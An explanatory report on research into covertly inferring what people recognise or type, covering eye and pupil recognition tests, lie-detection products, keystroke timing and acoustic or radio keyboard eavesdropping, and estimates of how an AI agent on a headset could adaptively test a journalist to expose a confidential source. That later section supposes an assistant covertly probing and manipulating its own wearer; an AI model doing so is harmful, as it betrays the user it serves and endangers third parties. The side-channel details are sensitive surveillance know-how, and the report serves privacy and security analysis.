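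A 2026 experiment by Weronika Celniak and colleagues points the other way. Milosavljević and colleagues report that its best classifier, also using four pictures at a time, separated thieves who were concealing their recognition from innocent people with about 95 percent accuracy. According to the Centre for Forensic Neuroscience, the same people took a polygraph version of the recognition test, and eye tracking was somewhat more accurate.

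The designs differed in several ways that could explain the gap. Celniak's participants looked at the pictures for 7.5 seconds instead of 5, saw every display three times, and were told to become familiar with all four pictures. They were also a more varied group than second-year psychology students. Perhaps most important, the classifier used pupil size, which Milosavljević and colleagues had to leave out. If pupil size explains the gap, controlling one's gaze protects against a system that tracks only gaze but may fail against one that also measures the pupils.

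In earlier work, Celniak, Słapczyńska and Krishnan (2025) turned each person's gaze into a heat map showing which parts of an image drew the most fixations. An image classifier then judged whether the person recognized the face, with 84.62 percent accuracy. That figure matches 11 correct answers out of 13, or 22 out of 26, so the test set may have been small.

### How well the person knows the face

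Less familiar faces leave much weaker traces. Millen and Hancock summarize an earlier experiment in which people lied about faces. The effect size d was 0.9 for people they knew personally, 0.5 for celebrities and 0.2 for faces they had seen briefly before the test. These correspond to AUCs of about 0.74, 0.64 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

The experiment with tutorial groups also showed that people can look at newly learned faces differently from well-known ones. Shortly before the test, the students learned ten strangers' faces and names until they could match them all twice in a row. They made more fixations on these faces than on those of complete strangers when they honestly identified them, but fewer when they denied knowing them. A detector that treats fewer fixations as a sign of recognition would have found the concealed faces and missed the honestly reported ones.

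Many laboratory recognition tests use pictures that people learned an hour or less before. Such pictures are a poor substitute for friends and colleagues, which affects how the results should be interpreted.

Results for faces don't reliably carry over to other images either. In a companion experiment, 35 students saw familiar places and objects, including the entrance to their university library, a university hoodie and a student ID card. They made fewer fixations on familiar items than on similar items from elsewhere, but the other signs of recognition were inconsistent, and one was reversed. People spend a smaller share of their fixations on the inner part of a familiar face, but the students spent a larger share on the middle of a familiar object. A method that detects recognition of faces may therefore not work for logos, buildings or documents.

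### Light and repetition

The pupil mainly controls how much light enters the eye. The Potsdam experiment used a professional photographer, consistent lighting and a background shade matched to each picture, and the difference in pupil response between classmates and strangers was still only about 3 percent of the response to the picture itself. A system that used ordinary photographs would have to predict the effect of each picture's brightness very precisely and also allow for the light in the room. Glancing from a dark photograph to a window changes a wearer's pupil size much more than recognizing a friend does.

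Researchers face the same difficulty in the laboratory. Milosavljević and colleagues dropped pupil size from their analysis because they tested people at different times of day and couldn't keep the room's light constant. A closed virtual-reality headset would have an advantage because it blocks outside light and its software controls every pixel, while glasses with a transparent display let daylight in.

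Showing the pictures many times helps much less than it does with EEG, because the pupil response to the probe item fades. By the tenth time the Potsdam students saw their own face, their pupils responded about as they did to a stranger's. Repetition also makes the irrelevant items familiar. A stranger's face widened the pupils more on the second showing than on the first, presumably because the students now recognized it.

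Using different photographs of the same person might slow this down. Millen and Hancock did so for the lecturers in their study, and used 12 new strangers in each round so that none became familiar. But the system then needs more pictures, and their brightness varies.

Recognition is also harder to detect in some people. In most of the Potsdam students, the pupils widened more for their own face than for other faces, but a few students showed almost no difference, and a few showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. Calibrating to each person could correct for this if their response stays the same over time. Schwetlick and colleagues did not test that, because each student came for a single session. They found that pupil size and microsaccades were only weakly related, so a detector that combined them might do better than one that used either alone.

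Freedom to look around may also make detection harder. Chen and colleagues detected recognition of a parent's face in more participants when they had to keep their eyes on a central dot than when they could move their eyes freely, as headset wearers do. Both rates were higher than the 22.6 percent of an earlier method without moving faces.

### Webcams, headsets and laboratory trackers

The equipment limits which of these signals a system can use. Fixations are the easiest because most last between a fifth and half of a second, long enough for a tracker that takes 60 measurements a second to time them reasonably well. Millen and Hancock used such a tracker, mounted below the screen, without a rest to hold the head still.

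Microsaccades are harder to measure because they cover less than one degree of the visual field and last only a few hundredths of a second. The Potsdam tracker took 500 measurements a second while a chin rest held each student's head still. An ordinary webcam takes about 30 pictures a second, so a whole microsaccade can fall between two of them.

Webcams have trouble measuring pupil size because the changes are so small. At 60 centimeters from the face, each pixel of a high-definition webcam with a 70-degree field of view covers about 0.4 millimeters. That is more than 30 times the difference in pupil size between seeing a classmate and seeing a stranger. Software can estimate an outline more finely than one pixel, but webcams also work in visible light, which makes a dark iris hard to distinguish from the pupil. Laboratory trackers avoid this problem by lighting the eye with infrared.

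A headset camera can measure the pupil much better because it sits a few centimeters from the eye, usually has its own infrared light, and moves with the head. If it spreads 400 pixels across a 30-millimeter view of the eye, each pixel covers 0.075 millimeters, and software that fits a curve to the whole edge of the pupil can measure changes smaller than that. Such a camera might detect a strong response, such as the one to a person's own face. Pupil changes caused by light and attention would probably still hide the response to an acquaintance's face unless the system could average over many pictures.

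*A privacy-preserving approach to streaming eye-tracking data (2021)* distinguishes two privacy risks. Inferring something about a person's mind requires both the eye data and a record of what they saw, but software can identify which user is wearing the headset from eye movements alone. Hiding the screen's content from an app that receives gaze data would therefore make recognition hard to infer, but it wouldn't keep the wearer anonymous.

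### EyeDetect and other lie detectors

Some companies sell eye tracking as a way to catch liars. The best-known product is EyeDetect, from the Utah company Converus. The person being tested answers true-or-false statements on a screen while an infrared camera records their pupils and eye movements. Some statements concern the matter under investigation, such as theft from an employer, and others concern a different matter. The software compares the two sets of responses, on the theory that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth and that this effort widens the pupils and changes how the person reads.

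Unlike the tests described above, this one has no probe item. It has the same weakness as the accusing-question polygraph. An innocent employee can see which statements are accusations, and their pupils may widen as they read them because their job depends on the result.

Accuracy on one kind of test is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the other. The experiments on familiar faces aren't evidence that EyeDetect can detect lies, and a successful trial of EyeDetect wouldn't show that a headset could identify a journalist's source. A headset assistant would also have difficulty giving the EyeDetect test unnoticed, because the wearer has to read and answer accusations.

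## Judging what typing reveals

Web forms can record the timing of every key press, and people fill them in every day without suspecting a test. Researchers have used typing to answer three questions, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

Typing rhythm is a habit, somewhat like handwriting, so a program with stored samples of a person's typing can check whether a new sample comes from the same person. This check doesn't reveal what the person knows.

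An eavesdropper who can't see what a person is typing may also try to reconstruct it from the timing, sound or vibration of the keys. Mainly outsiders would need to do this, because an app that receives the key presses already has the text.

The last question is whether the typist knows the content from long use. Only this question resembles recognition, but it is about typing fluency. A journalist can recognize a source's face after one meeting but may never have typed the source's name, and a clerk may fluently type the names of people they wouldn't recognize.

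### Unexpected questions about a claimed identity

*Covert lie detection using keyboard dynamics* (Monaro, Galante and colleagues, 2018) tested whether typed answers could expose people with a false identity. Half of the 60 students answered truthfully. The other half memorized the details on a fake identity card that carried their own photograph, and had to recall them correctly twice before the test.

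Everyone then typed answers to 18 questions. Four were about things the experimenter could see, such as hair color, and everyone answered those honestly. Eight were about the kind of detail on the card, such as name, year of birth and address. The other six were unexpected questions about facts that follow from the card but don't appear on it, such as the person's zodiac sign or the capital of their home region. Someone born on December 2 probably knows they are a Sagittarius, but someone who learned that date a few minutes ago has to work it out.

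Among the 40 students whose answers trained the classifiers, the liars got 81 of 120 unexpected questions wrong, and the truth tellers got three wrong. On the memorized details, the liars made only three mistakes in 160 answers. They typically took about 3.5 seconds to start typing, compared with 1.6 for truth tellers. Four classifiers then judged the other 20 students with 90 to 100 percent accuracy, which the paper summarizes as around 95 percent.

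Most of this accuracy came from the wrong answers. Without data on errors, the classifiers were right only about 68 percent of the time on the 20 new students, but they stayed at about 95 percent without data on the delay before typing. Of the 62 measures the researchers collected, only errors and response times differed reliably between the groups. How long people held the keys and how quickly they moved between them did not, although a strict statistical threshold and a small sample could have hidden modest differences. A website could get much of the same benefit without timing keystrokes by calculating the zodiac sign from the birth date and checking the answer.

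The result held up fairly well outside the laboratory. The same classifiers were right 86 to 91 percent of the time on 151 people who took the test online. Their average age was 41, compared with about 23 in the laboratory. But the researchers had excluded about half of the 297 people who started the online test, many because they used a phone or tablet, didn't finish, or had a browser that didn't record every key release.

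False alarms would be a bigger problem for a real service, which may have no data from known liars to train on. When Monaro and colleagues trained a classifier only on truth tellers, it caught all ten new liars but also flagged three of the ten new truth tellers. If impostors are rare, nearly everyone flagged at that error rate would be honest.

People could also beat the test by preparing for it. The students had spent only a few minutes with their false identities, and nobody knew the questions in advance. The émigré in Lykken's experiment, who had kept up a false identity under interrogation, might well have known the zodiac sign that went with it.

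### Names that people type from habit

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Type Me the Truth!*, Monaro, Spolaor and colleagues (2017) collected true and false registration details from 190 people and distinguished the two with more than 75 percent accuracy, without any earlier sample of the person's typing. The details people typed differently when lying included names and email addresses. If the errors were evenly split and the scores followed a bell curve, 75 percent accuracy would correspond to an AUC of about 0.83, and the later experiment's 68 percent to about 0.75. Reaction-time tests for concealed information fall in the same range.

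The difference may not come from fluency alone, since people who are lying may also hesitate while they invent or recall an answer. A cleaner test would compare how people type their own name with how they type an unfamiliar name they have no reason to hide.

*Are You, You?*, a later paper on identity fraud, also proposes using typing rhythm to check whether people are who they claim to be. It cites a 2010 study of skilled typists by Matthew Crump and Gordon Logan, who found evidence that typists control individual keystrokes at the level of whole words. This would help explain why people type a familiar name as a single practiced movement.

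If fluency is strong enough, it might reveal a name that the person never typed during the recording. CREST, a British center for research on security threats, describes a test of this with 84 people. For each pair of letters in the text, the researchers measured the time between releasing the first key and pressing the second, expecting people to be quicker on pairs from their own names. A classifier identified those pairs with a balanced accuracy of about 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

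That isn't enough to read a name. There are 676 possible pairs of letters, and a name like "Maria" contains four of them. A classifier with a 70 percent hit rate and a 30 percent false alarm rate would flag about 204 pairs, of which about three would belong to the name. Choosing from a short list of names would be easier, because the system could add up the evidence for all the pairs in each name. For a name with six pairs, the combined AUC could reach about 0.97 if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since some pairs are quick for everybody. People have also typed a source's name far less often than their own, so the signal may be weaker.

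The same project tried to infer native language from the typing of 492 people. Its classifier separated native English speakers from the rest with 71 percent balanced accuracy, and it picked the right one of five languages 45 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. Inferring a trait like native language doesn't show that the typist recognizes any particular word.

Typing can also show whether the words are the typist's own. Roh, Kumar and Ngo (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes*, had 69 students write their own answers, paraphrase ChatGPT's answers, and copy them word for word. Software identified original writing and copying more easily than paraphrasing, and it did much better than human judges. Features such as pauses, bursts and deletions carried over better to new kinds of questions than the timing of individual keys did. An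 earlier English-language study that they review separated unaided from assisted writing with at most 85.7 percent accuracy, and accuracy was lower for new people and new data sets.

### Mouse movements

The unexpected questions were first used in a mouse test. People claimed an identity with a particular birth date, then clicked "yes" or "no" to questions such as "Are you 26 years old?" Liars made more mistakes than truth-tellers and moved the cursor along different paths and at different speeds, apparently because they had to calculate the answer while moving. The mouse test requires someone to write suitable yes-or-no questions beforehand, so Monaro's group switched to typed answers for online forms.

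These tests detect that a person lacks knowledge they should have, while a concealed information test looks for knowledge that the person claims not to have. Jeffrey Jenkins and colleagues used mouse movements for that purpose in a 2019 paper. On a headset that people control by looking, gaze movements toward a button might serve a similar role, but the mouse experiments can't show how well that would work.

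### Reading text from key timing

The idea of inferring text from key timing goes back to *Timing Analysis of Keystrokes and Timing Attacks on SSH* (Song, Wagner and Tian, 2001). The SSH protocol encrypts a connection to a distant computer. In an interactive session, it sent each keystroke in its own packet as soon as the user pressed the key. Someone watching the network couldn't read the packets but could see when each one left, and therefore how much time passed between keys.

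Those gaps depend partly on which keys the person presses. People usually type two letters faster with different hands than with the same finger, so a short gap makes some pairs of letters more likely and others less likely. One gap reveals little, but the gaps across a whole password can rule out many combinations.

Song and colleagues found that keystroke timing could speed up an exhaustive search for a password by a factor of 50, or about 5.6 bits of information. A password of eight random lowercase letters has 37.6 bits of uncertainty, so an attacker with this advantage would still face about four billion possibilities. The gain matters more for a weak password. The CERT Coordination Center listed the leak as a vulnerability the same year, in *Weaknesses in the SSH protocol simplify brute-force attacks against passwords* (2001). Later software has tried to hide the timing.

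Keystroke timing can also leak when a keyboard shares a channel with something else. Ranney, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *USBSnoop*, plugged a keyboard and a mouse into the same USB hub. The mouse sent constant updates, and each key press delayed them slightly, so a program that could read only the mouse's updates could time the keys. The typed words came from a list of 7,658 common passwords, without capital letters or corrections. Picking one password from that list takes 12.9 bits of information, which is much easier than recovering an arbitrary string. The mouse also sat on a rotating surface that kept it moving, and the rest of the computer's USB traffic ran separately, so the signal would probably be noisier at an ordinary desk.

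### Keyboard sound

Sound reveals more than timing does because each key makes a slightly different noise, depending on its position and on how the keyboard vibrates. Older demonstrations usually trained and tested a detector on the same keyboard, so they didn't show whether it would work on a stranger's laptop.

In *DECKER* (Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), 53 people typed on 37 laptop keyboards while microphones recorded them from nearby, from inside the laptop and over an internet call. Four standard models identified 88 to 95 percent of keys on keyboards from their training data, but only 48 to 58 percent on other keyboards, because they had largely learned how each laptop sounds. The researchers then built a detector that filters out the laptop's own sound, trains on simulated keyboards, and learns to ignore clues about which keyboard is being used. It identified 98.9 percent of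 keys on keyboards from its training data and 81.3 percent on others.

*Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards* (Maurya, 2026) gives results for other changes. The last column shows how often the correct key was among the detector's five best guesses.

| What was new to the detector | Correct key | Correct key among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 81.3% | 95.7% |
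| Person | 82.7% | 96.2% |
| Surroundings, such as a café instead of a quiet room | 78.9% | 94.1% |
| Recording device, such as a phone or an internet call | 74.6% | 91.8% |

The results for a new person and a new keyboard may be close because many people brought their own laptop, so a new person was often also using a new keyboard.

A language model can then correct mistakes by choosing whichever of the likely keys form sensible text. With GPT-4, a 2023 model, the share of characters identified correctly on unfamiliar keyboards rose from 81.3 to 93.2 percent, and the share of sentences that matched exactly rose from 42.6 to 72.8 percent.

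The sentence figures should be treated with caution. If 81.3 percent of keys are right and the errors are independent, a detector should get every key in a 40-character sentence right about once in 4,000 attempts, but the reported rate is 42.6 percent. Either the errors were concentrated in a few bad recordings or the sentence scoring was more lenient than it appears. Every participant also typed the same paragraph, which begins with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." A language model can finish that sentence from memory, and a detector may learn which keys tend to follow one another in a fixed text. Using the same text probably inflated the character results too, but it is unclear by how much.

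Okada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Keystroke Noise to Text*, avoided some of these problems by using no labeled recordings. Their system groups keystrokes that sound alike, then uses language models to work out which letter each group stands for, much as a person would solve a substitution cipher. It repeats the process, using each improved guess at the text to refine the groups.

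The researchers recorded three business-style emails on each of four laptops, with a phone beside the keyboard. After 150 keystrokes, the new system's average score was 0.941, where 1 means a perfect match, so roughly six characters in 100 needed correction. Two older methods scored 0.397 and 0.311 on the same recordings, even after a language model cleaned up their output. The new system's score rose from 0.442 after 100 keystrokes to 0.977 after 200.

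It also generally reached about 0.9 with 150 to 250 keystrokes when a contact microphone picked up vibrations three meters away on the same desk or through a wall, and when the sound came through an online meeting. The meeting results depend on noise suppression being off.

Background conversation hindered the attack more. At 60 decibels, roughly the level of ordinary speech, the score for the desk recording after 200 keystrokes fell to 0.365. Through the wall, even 40 decibels of background voices cut it to 0.258. The typing was fairly slow, at about 37 words per minute, which kept the sounds of separate keys from overlapping. The attack wasn't fully automatic, because a person checked the detected keystrokes and picked out one press of the space bar by ear.

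### Why random passwords resist correction

Language models help because ordinary text is predictable. If the sound could be either "hello" or "jello" in a greeting, the context shows that it is "hello". Context doesn't help with a random password, because each character is equally likely whatever came before.

Maurya and colleagues found that a language model raised the share of passwords recovered exactly by 8 to 12 percentage points for passwords people made up, but by no more than 2 to 3 points for random ones. They also report a separate test over internet calls, in which another detector got 31.2 percent of characters wrong in random strings without a language model and about 27.9 percent wrong with one. With the language model, its error rate on ordinary text fell to 8.1 percent.

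But eavesdropping could still expose a random password. If errors were independent, a detector with 81.3 percent accuracy per key would get all 12 characters right about 8 percent of the time, and the correct character would be among its top five guesses for every key about 59 percent of the time. Those guesses form about 244 million combinations, or 28 bits, compared with 62 bits for 12 random lowercase letters and digits. A login page that blocks repeated attempts would still stop an attacker, but someone who had stolen an encrypted file and could guess without limit might open it.

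The protection can also weaken while a person types other things. In *RadKey*, Wang, Qian and Zeng (2026) hid a battery-free tag, about an inch across, under a desk. Typing made the tag vibrate, which changed the radio signal it reflected, and a receiver could read that signal through a concrete wall. When one of the ten participants typed ordinary text, a language model corrected the detector's output, and the detector retrained itself on the corrected version, adapting to the sounds and vibrations of that person's typing on that keyboard.

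Accuracy on ordinary text rose from 84.8 to 97.7 percent. It also rose from 80.1 to 88.3 percent on input without normal sentences, even though the language model couldn't correct that input directly. For a 12-character random password, the improvement would raise the chance of getting every character right from about 7 to 22 percent. The gain for random passwords may be smaller, because the input without normal sentences also included email addresses and computer commands, which are partly predictable. The attack also requires someone to plant the tag and know the keyboard model.

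### What would hold up outside the experiments

Of these results, recovering ordinary prose from the sound of typing is the most likely to work in practice. Two separate groups have done it with different methods, one on unfamiliar keyboards and the other without labeled recordings. It needs a quiet setting, a well-placed microphone and a few sentences of typing. A headset whose microphone picks up typing on the wearer's laptop could meet these conditions, and no recognition test would be needed. A laptop's motion sensors may also reveal the text.

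An unusual name would probably be harder to recover than the sentence around it, since the language model has less information to predict it from. Okada and colleagues' emails contained only simple names, so a source with a rare surname might be partly protected. But if the surrounding text gave the source's job and employer, the attacker might not need the name to identify them.

Unexpected questions should also work outside the laboratory on people who haven't prepared, mainly because those people give wrong answers. There is weaker evidence that typing rhythm alone can show whether someone knows a name from long use. Pasted text, autocomplete and password managers would remove much of the signal, and fatigue or a new keyboard could change the rhythm for reasons unrelated to memory.

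When an app can see the text, what a person types usually reveals more than how they type it. A journalist who enters a source's name in a search box has shown that they know the name. Their typing rhythm might also show that they have typed it many times before, which could distinguish a regular contact from someone they had just read about in the news.

Typing could also help confirm a result from another sensor. In the earlier example with ten faces, a positive recognition test was right 47 percent of the time. Suppose a fluency test on the same person's name had a hit rate of 70 percent and a false alarm rate of 30 percent. If it also came out positive, the chance that the wearer knows that person would rise to about 67 percent.

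This assumes that the two tests make independent errors, which is plausible when a bright photograph causes one error and an easy sequence of keys causes the other. The assumption is less plausible for a celebrity, because the wearer may recognize the face and have typed the name often without ever having met the person.

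## Estimating what an AI agent with sensors could extract

An AI agent on a headset would receive the same pupil, gaze and typing data as any other program with the same permissions, but it could use the data differently from a fixed test. An agent that reads the wearer's calendar and messages might narrow down the candidates before it shows any pictures. It could choose each picture based on the last response, show pictures during ordinary interaction, combine several signals, and learn over months how the wearer reacts. Researchers have tested parts of this approach, mostly on cooperative volunteers and mostly for purposes other than recognition.

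No agent can extract more information from a recording than the recording contains. A more capable agent can only choose better questions and make better use of prior information. It therefore helps to estimate first how much information the best possible questions could reveal.

### The smallest number of questions

Suppose a detector flags 80 percent of the faces a person knows and 20 percent of the faces they don't know. The journalist in the headset case knows exactly one of ten people, each equally likely. The assistant shows one face and gets a yes or a no from the detector. The average information it gains, in bits, is:

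information per question = H(q) − H(0.2)

Here q is the chance of a yes, and H(q) = −q log2(q) − (1 − q) log2(1 − q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no result. The detector's mistakes contribute H(0.2) = 0.72 bits of that entropy for every question, because the detector is wrong 20 percent of the time on both known and unknown faces.

For one face out of ten, the chance of a yes is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.26. H(0.26) is 0.83 bits, and subtracting H(0.2), which is 0.72 bits, leaves about 0.10 bits from the question. The yield is low because the assistant already expects a no and usually gets one.

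The most informative question splits the candidates evenly, so that yes and no are equally likely. With ten people, this could be one photograph of five of them, if the detector worked as well on a group as on a single face. Then H(q) is 1 and the question yields 0.28 bits, the most this detector can provide per question. Dividing the uncertainty in a secret, in bits, by 0.28 gives the smallest average number of questions that could identify it.

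| Secret | Uncertainty | Ideal questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which one of ten people the wearer knows | 3.32 bits | 12 |
| Month of birth | 3.58 bits | 13 |
| Which of ten people the wearer knows, from none to all | 10 bits | 36 |
| A four-digit code, if all codes are equally likely | 13.3 bits | 48 |

Someone willing to be wrong one time in ten would need about nine ideal questions for the ten faces instead of 12.

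The choice of which face to show next matters even if the assistant can show only one at a time. After one positive response, the chance that the wearer knows that person rises from 10 to 31 percent. Showing the same face again would yield 0.24 bits of information, compared with 0.08 for any other face. A fixed test spends many showings on faces that earlier responses have almost ruled out. A test that showed each of the ten faces five times and picked the one with the most positive responses would take 50 showings and be right about 89 percent of the time. Even perfect questions could therefore save at most about four-fifths of the showings.

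### Why real tests need more

The 80/20 detector is much better than a single glance at a face. If scores follow a bell curve, its effect size d is about 1.7, slightly above the 1.59 that Knappe and colleagues found for P300 tests. But a complete P300 test can take 20 to 25 minutes, so 12 could take four to five hours. Testing several faces in one session would save some of that time.

The 2012 experiment with a gaming headset gives a more realistic rate. In tasks of roughly 90 seconds, its detector's first guess among ten answers was right about 20 percent of the time. A guess with that accuracy provides about 0.06 bits, so identifying the right answer would take at least 52 tasks, or 78 minutes of viewing. For birth months, the detector was right almost 60 percent of the time, so each task provided about 1.2 bits and three tasks might be enough. The total depends far more on how well the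 person knows the item than on how cleverly the questions are chosen.

The ideal question also suits the P300 poorly, because the P300 depends on rare items and an even split makes familiar items as common as unfamiliar ones. *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus* points out that the usual test format needs several plausible alternatives, which rules out yes-or-no questions such as whether a culprit wore a mask. If familiar items can make up only one in five of those shown, each question yields at most 0.18 bits, and the ten faces need about 18 questions even if the detector is otherwise as good. The pupil response doesn't seem to require rarity, but it is very small for an acquaintance.

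The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. In the worst case, every error repeats exactly, and showing the faces again adds no information. One pass through the ten faces would flag two or three people on average, with a 20 percent chance of missing the right one.

People also tire, and their responses fade with repetition, as the Potsdam students' did. An agent could spread the showings over weeks to avoid this, but nobody seems to have measured how fully the response to a known face recovers between showings.

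### Starting from a shortlist

Suppose the journalist has 1,000 contacts and the assistant can narrow the possible sources to ten by reading the journalist's calendar and messages. This removes 6.6 bits of uncertainty before any sensor is used, as much as 24 ideal questions would. The sensors then have to supply only the remaining 3.3 bits, or 2.6 bits if the messages already make one of the ten as likely as the other nine combined.

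The best evidence that a prior guess speeds up a recognition-like test comes from P300 spellers, where a language model can predict the next letter. Parthasarathy, Soetedjo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation Of P300 Speller Performance Using Large Language Models*, simulated typing with EEG recordings from 78 volunteers. Highlighting likely letters earlier made typing about 10 percent faster, and letting the model also suggest whole words raised the gain to about 40 percent. *Sequential Best-Arm Identification with Application to Brain-Computer Interface* (2023) had already proposed using a language model to speed up P300 spelling.

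These were simulations with small, old models such as GPT-2, and the volunteers were trying to communicate. English is also very predictable, whereas a journalist tries to keep a confidential source out of predictable records. The gain might therefore be quite a bit larger or smaller in the headset case. But a good prior guess reduces the number of showings needed with any sensor.

AI models can also infer a lot about a person from ordinary text and pictures, without measuring any bodily response. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Through Their Eyes*, 17 people in China described what they thought vision-language models (models that take images as well as text) could tell from their videos. Fourteen mentioned location or activities, and 13 mentioned age or gender. One participant reported that a model had named their street from a photograph of a pigeon. Another said a model got their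 location right once and wrong later. These impressions don't establish how accurate the models are, but the paper cites other work in which such models clearly outperformed earlier methods on tests of inferring private attributes.

Smart glasses make this kind of inference easier because they supply the pictures. *SAGE* (2026) is about protecting the images that glasses send to a vision-language model. In one of its tests, the model answers an everyday question and separate questions about private attributes from the same image. In the headset case, the outward-facing camera might simply record the journalist meeting the source.

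*The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (2025) lists what researchers have inferred by linking eye-tracking data to what a person was looking at, including identity, gender, sexual preference, stress, body mass index and health. The list doesn't include familiarity with a particular person, but an agent could use these inferences to judge some candidates more likely than others.

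### Choosing the next item from earlier responses

The closest test of adaptive questioning used skin conductance and predates today's AI agents by a decade. Meijer, Bente and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Concealed Information from Groups Using a Dynamic Questioning Approach*, had 20 groups of five students plan a mock terrorist attack. Each group chose one of five countries, then one of five cities in that country and one of five streets in that city, so there were 125 possible locations.

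All five members sat in the same room with sensors on their fingers while the examiner went through the countries. Software averaged their responses. If one country drew a clearly larger response than the others, the examiner moved on to cities in that country, and then to streets in the chosen city. If nothing stood out after three rounds, the test stopped without a verdict.

The test found the right country for 19 of the 20 groups, the right city for 13 of those 19, and the right street for seven of those 13. It named a wrong location for four groups and was inconclusive for nine. Random guessing would almost never have found the exact street.

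Because the test followed up on responses, groups that reached the last stage heard about 34 scored options on average, instead of the 250 needed to read out all 125 locations twice. But each stage depended on the one before it. For two groups, the test followed up the wrong city and then selected a street there, although the group had never seen any of those streets. When Meijer and colleagues applied the same rule to random numbers, it still selected an option 21 percent of the time.

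The signal also weakened as the test went on. For individual participants, the effect size fell from 1.12 (AUC 0.79) for the country to 0.53 (AUC 0.65) for the city and the street. The researchers found only limited evidence that people had stopped reacting. Another possible explanation is that a street name means little to someone who picked it from a list a few minutes earlier.

Averaging five people who shared a secret raised the effect sizes to 2.70, 1.67 and 1.66. A headset has one wearer, so an agent would have to repeat its measurements to make up the difference. An agent could also do better than the 2013 rule by revisiting an earlier choice when the evidence for it weakened. This should help with chance errors, but not when the wearer knows the wrong city well.

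Brain-wave research has similar ideas but little evidence from unwilling people. *Adaptive Stimulus Selection in ERP-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces by Maximizing Expected Discrimination Gain* (2017) proposes choosing each flash of a speller by how much information it is expected to add to the EEG so far, the principle behind the 0.24-bit and 0.08-bit figures above. At the time, few speller studies had used earlier responses. A search for an unknown detail can also work without adaptation. In the mock-attack study described earlier, the P300 test identified 21 of the 36 details that the 12 planners had chosen, with no false identifications.

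### Items placed in ordinary interaction

A wearer who sees ten faces in a row may notice that they are being tested, but probably won't if the same faces appear over a month among news stories and suggested contacts. Spreading the faces out would give the agent more time and an unsuspecting subject, but it would lose control over timing and attention, because the wearer might be walking or talking when a face appears.

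In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026), the entrepreneur and augmented-reality researcher Louis Rosenberg compares AI eyewear to a thermostat, which measures the temperature of a house, adjusts the heating and measures again. Eyewear could show or say something, measure the wearer's reaction, adjust what comes next and repeat. In one example, a customer in a coffeehouse overhears a couple at the next table and doesn't realize that the glasses generated them. The system tracks the customer's gaze, face and pupils to detect when the customer starts listening, then steers the couple's conversation toward a car that a sponsor wants to sell.

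Rosenberg is worried about persuasion and reports no experiment. A system used to find out whom the wearer knows would need the same loop, with a name or a face in place of the sales pitch. Its task might be easier, since it would only have to detect a response, not change anyone's mind. But a smile or a glance that shows interest doesn't necessarily mean the wearer knows the person, because people can be interested in a conversation about someone they have never met.

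There is some evidence that a talking agent could strengthen the response. *Face and Voice as Social Stimuli Enhance Differential Physiological Responding* reports that presenting a concealed information test with a face and a voice increases the difference between responses to the probe and responses to the other items. It is unknown whether this holds for an animated assistant that the wearer sees every day.

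Many current smart glasses limit the loop because they have no display, so an assistant on them can speak a name but can't show a face. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 studies, reports that shipments of glasses without displays rose by 210 percent from 2023 to 2024 and more than doubled again in 2025. It forecasts that shipments of glasses with see-through displays will grow faster, reaching about four times their 2026 level by 2030.

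### Combining signals

If several signals make independent errors and their scores follow bell curves, their effect sizes combine as follows:

combined d = √(d1² + d2² + …)

Three independent signals with d = 0.5 each give a combined d of 0.87, which raises the AUC from 0.64 to 0.73. Matching the 80/20 detector would take about 11 such signals, or 11 independent readings of one, because the combined d grows only with the square root of the number of signals or readings.

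Combining sensors reduces errors that affect only one of them, such as mistaking pupils widened by a loud noise for a sign of recognition. It can't correct errors caused by a stranger's resemblance to someone the wearer knows, which could produce false signs of recognition in the pupils, gaze and brain waves at once.

Gaze, camera and head-motion data complemented each other in a different task, detecting when someone is reading. For *Reading Recognition in the Wild*, Yang, Alam and colleagues (2025) recorded about 100 hours of daily activity from 111 people wearing research glasses and trained a model on the data. Gaze worked when the text was too dark or too far away for the camera, while the camera worked for short texts such as signs, where the eyes hardly move in a reading pattern. Head motion revealed little by itself but helped distinguish reading from turning the head.

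Reading is much easier to detect than recognition because it moves the eyes in long, regular sweeps. Yang and colleagues want glasses to record what their wearer has read so that an assistant can refer to it later. The assistant would learn more from a record that the journalist had read a particular person's letter than from any change in pupil size.

### AI assistants that interpret gaze

Researchers already give gaze data to language models, but to estimate how hard people are thinking or where they are confused, not what they recognize. Their results help us judge how well an agent could learn to interpret one person's gaze.

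*GazeMind* (2026), from Meta Reality Labs Research, Northwestern University and the company HarmonEyes, estimates mental effort from eye tracking on glasses. The system turns the last five seconds of gaze data into a table of features such as blinks, fixation length and pupil size, and gives the table to the language model GPT-4o. The model also receives rules for interpreting gaze in the current task, a description of the wearer's type, and three similar examples from other people, each with a known answer.

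The researchers collected over 40 hours of recordings from 152 people, who rated their own mental effort every 15 to 30 seconds while reading, playing a card game or doing a listening task. The system identified the correct effort level out of three 62.7 percent of the time for 46 people whose data it had not seen. Conventional models trained on the same data scored 33 to 38 percent, and guessing would score about 33.

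GPT-4o with only the gaze table was right 39.6 percent of the time. Adding rules for the task raised this to 45.3 percent, and adding the wearer's profile raised it to 49.1 percent. The labeled examples accounted for the rest of the improvement. The profile came from a five-minute listening task and placed each person in one of three groups, such as people whose pupils barely react. Without it, the model could mistake naturally unusual pupils for a sign of effort.

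This is the best evidence that knowing a person helps an AI model read them, but the effect was only about four percentage points. The larger gain came from labeled examples, which would be hard to obtain for a recognition detector. An assistant that knew the wearer's family could use photographs of them as labeled examples of familiar faces, which would make calibration easier. But people respond much more strongly to a parent than to an occasional contact, so a detector calibrated on relatives might miss the source.

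GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model would probably reason better about the same table, but it would still have only five seconds of data. The people's own ratings were also imprecise, which limits how accurate any model could appear.

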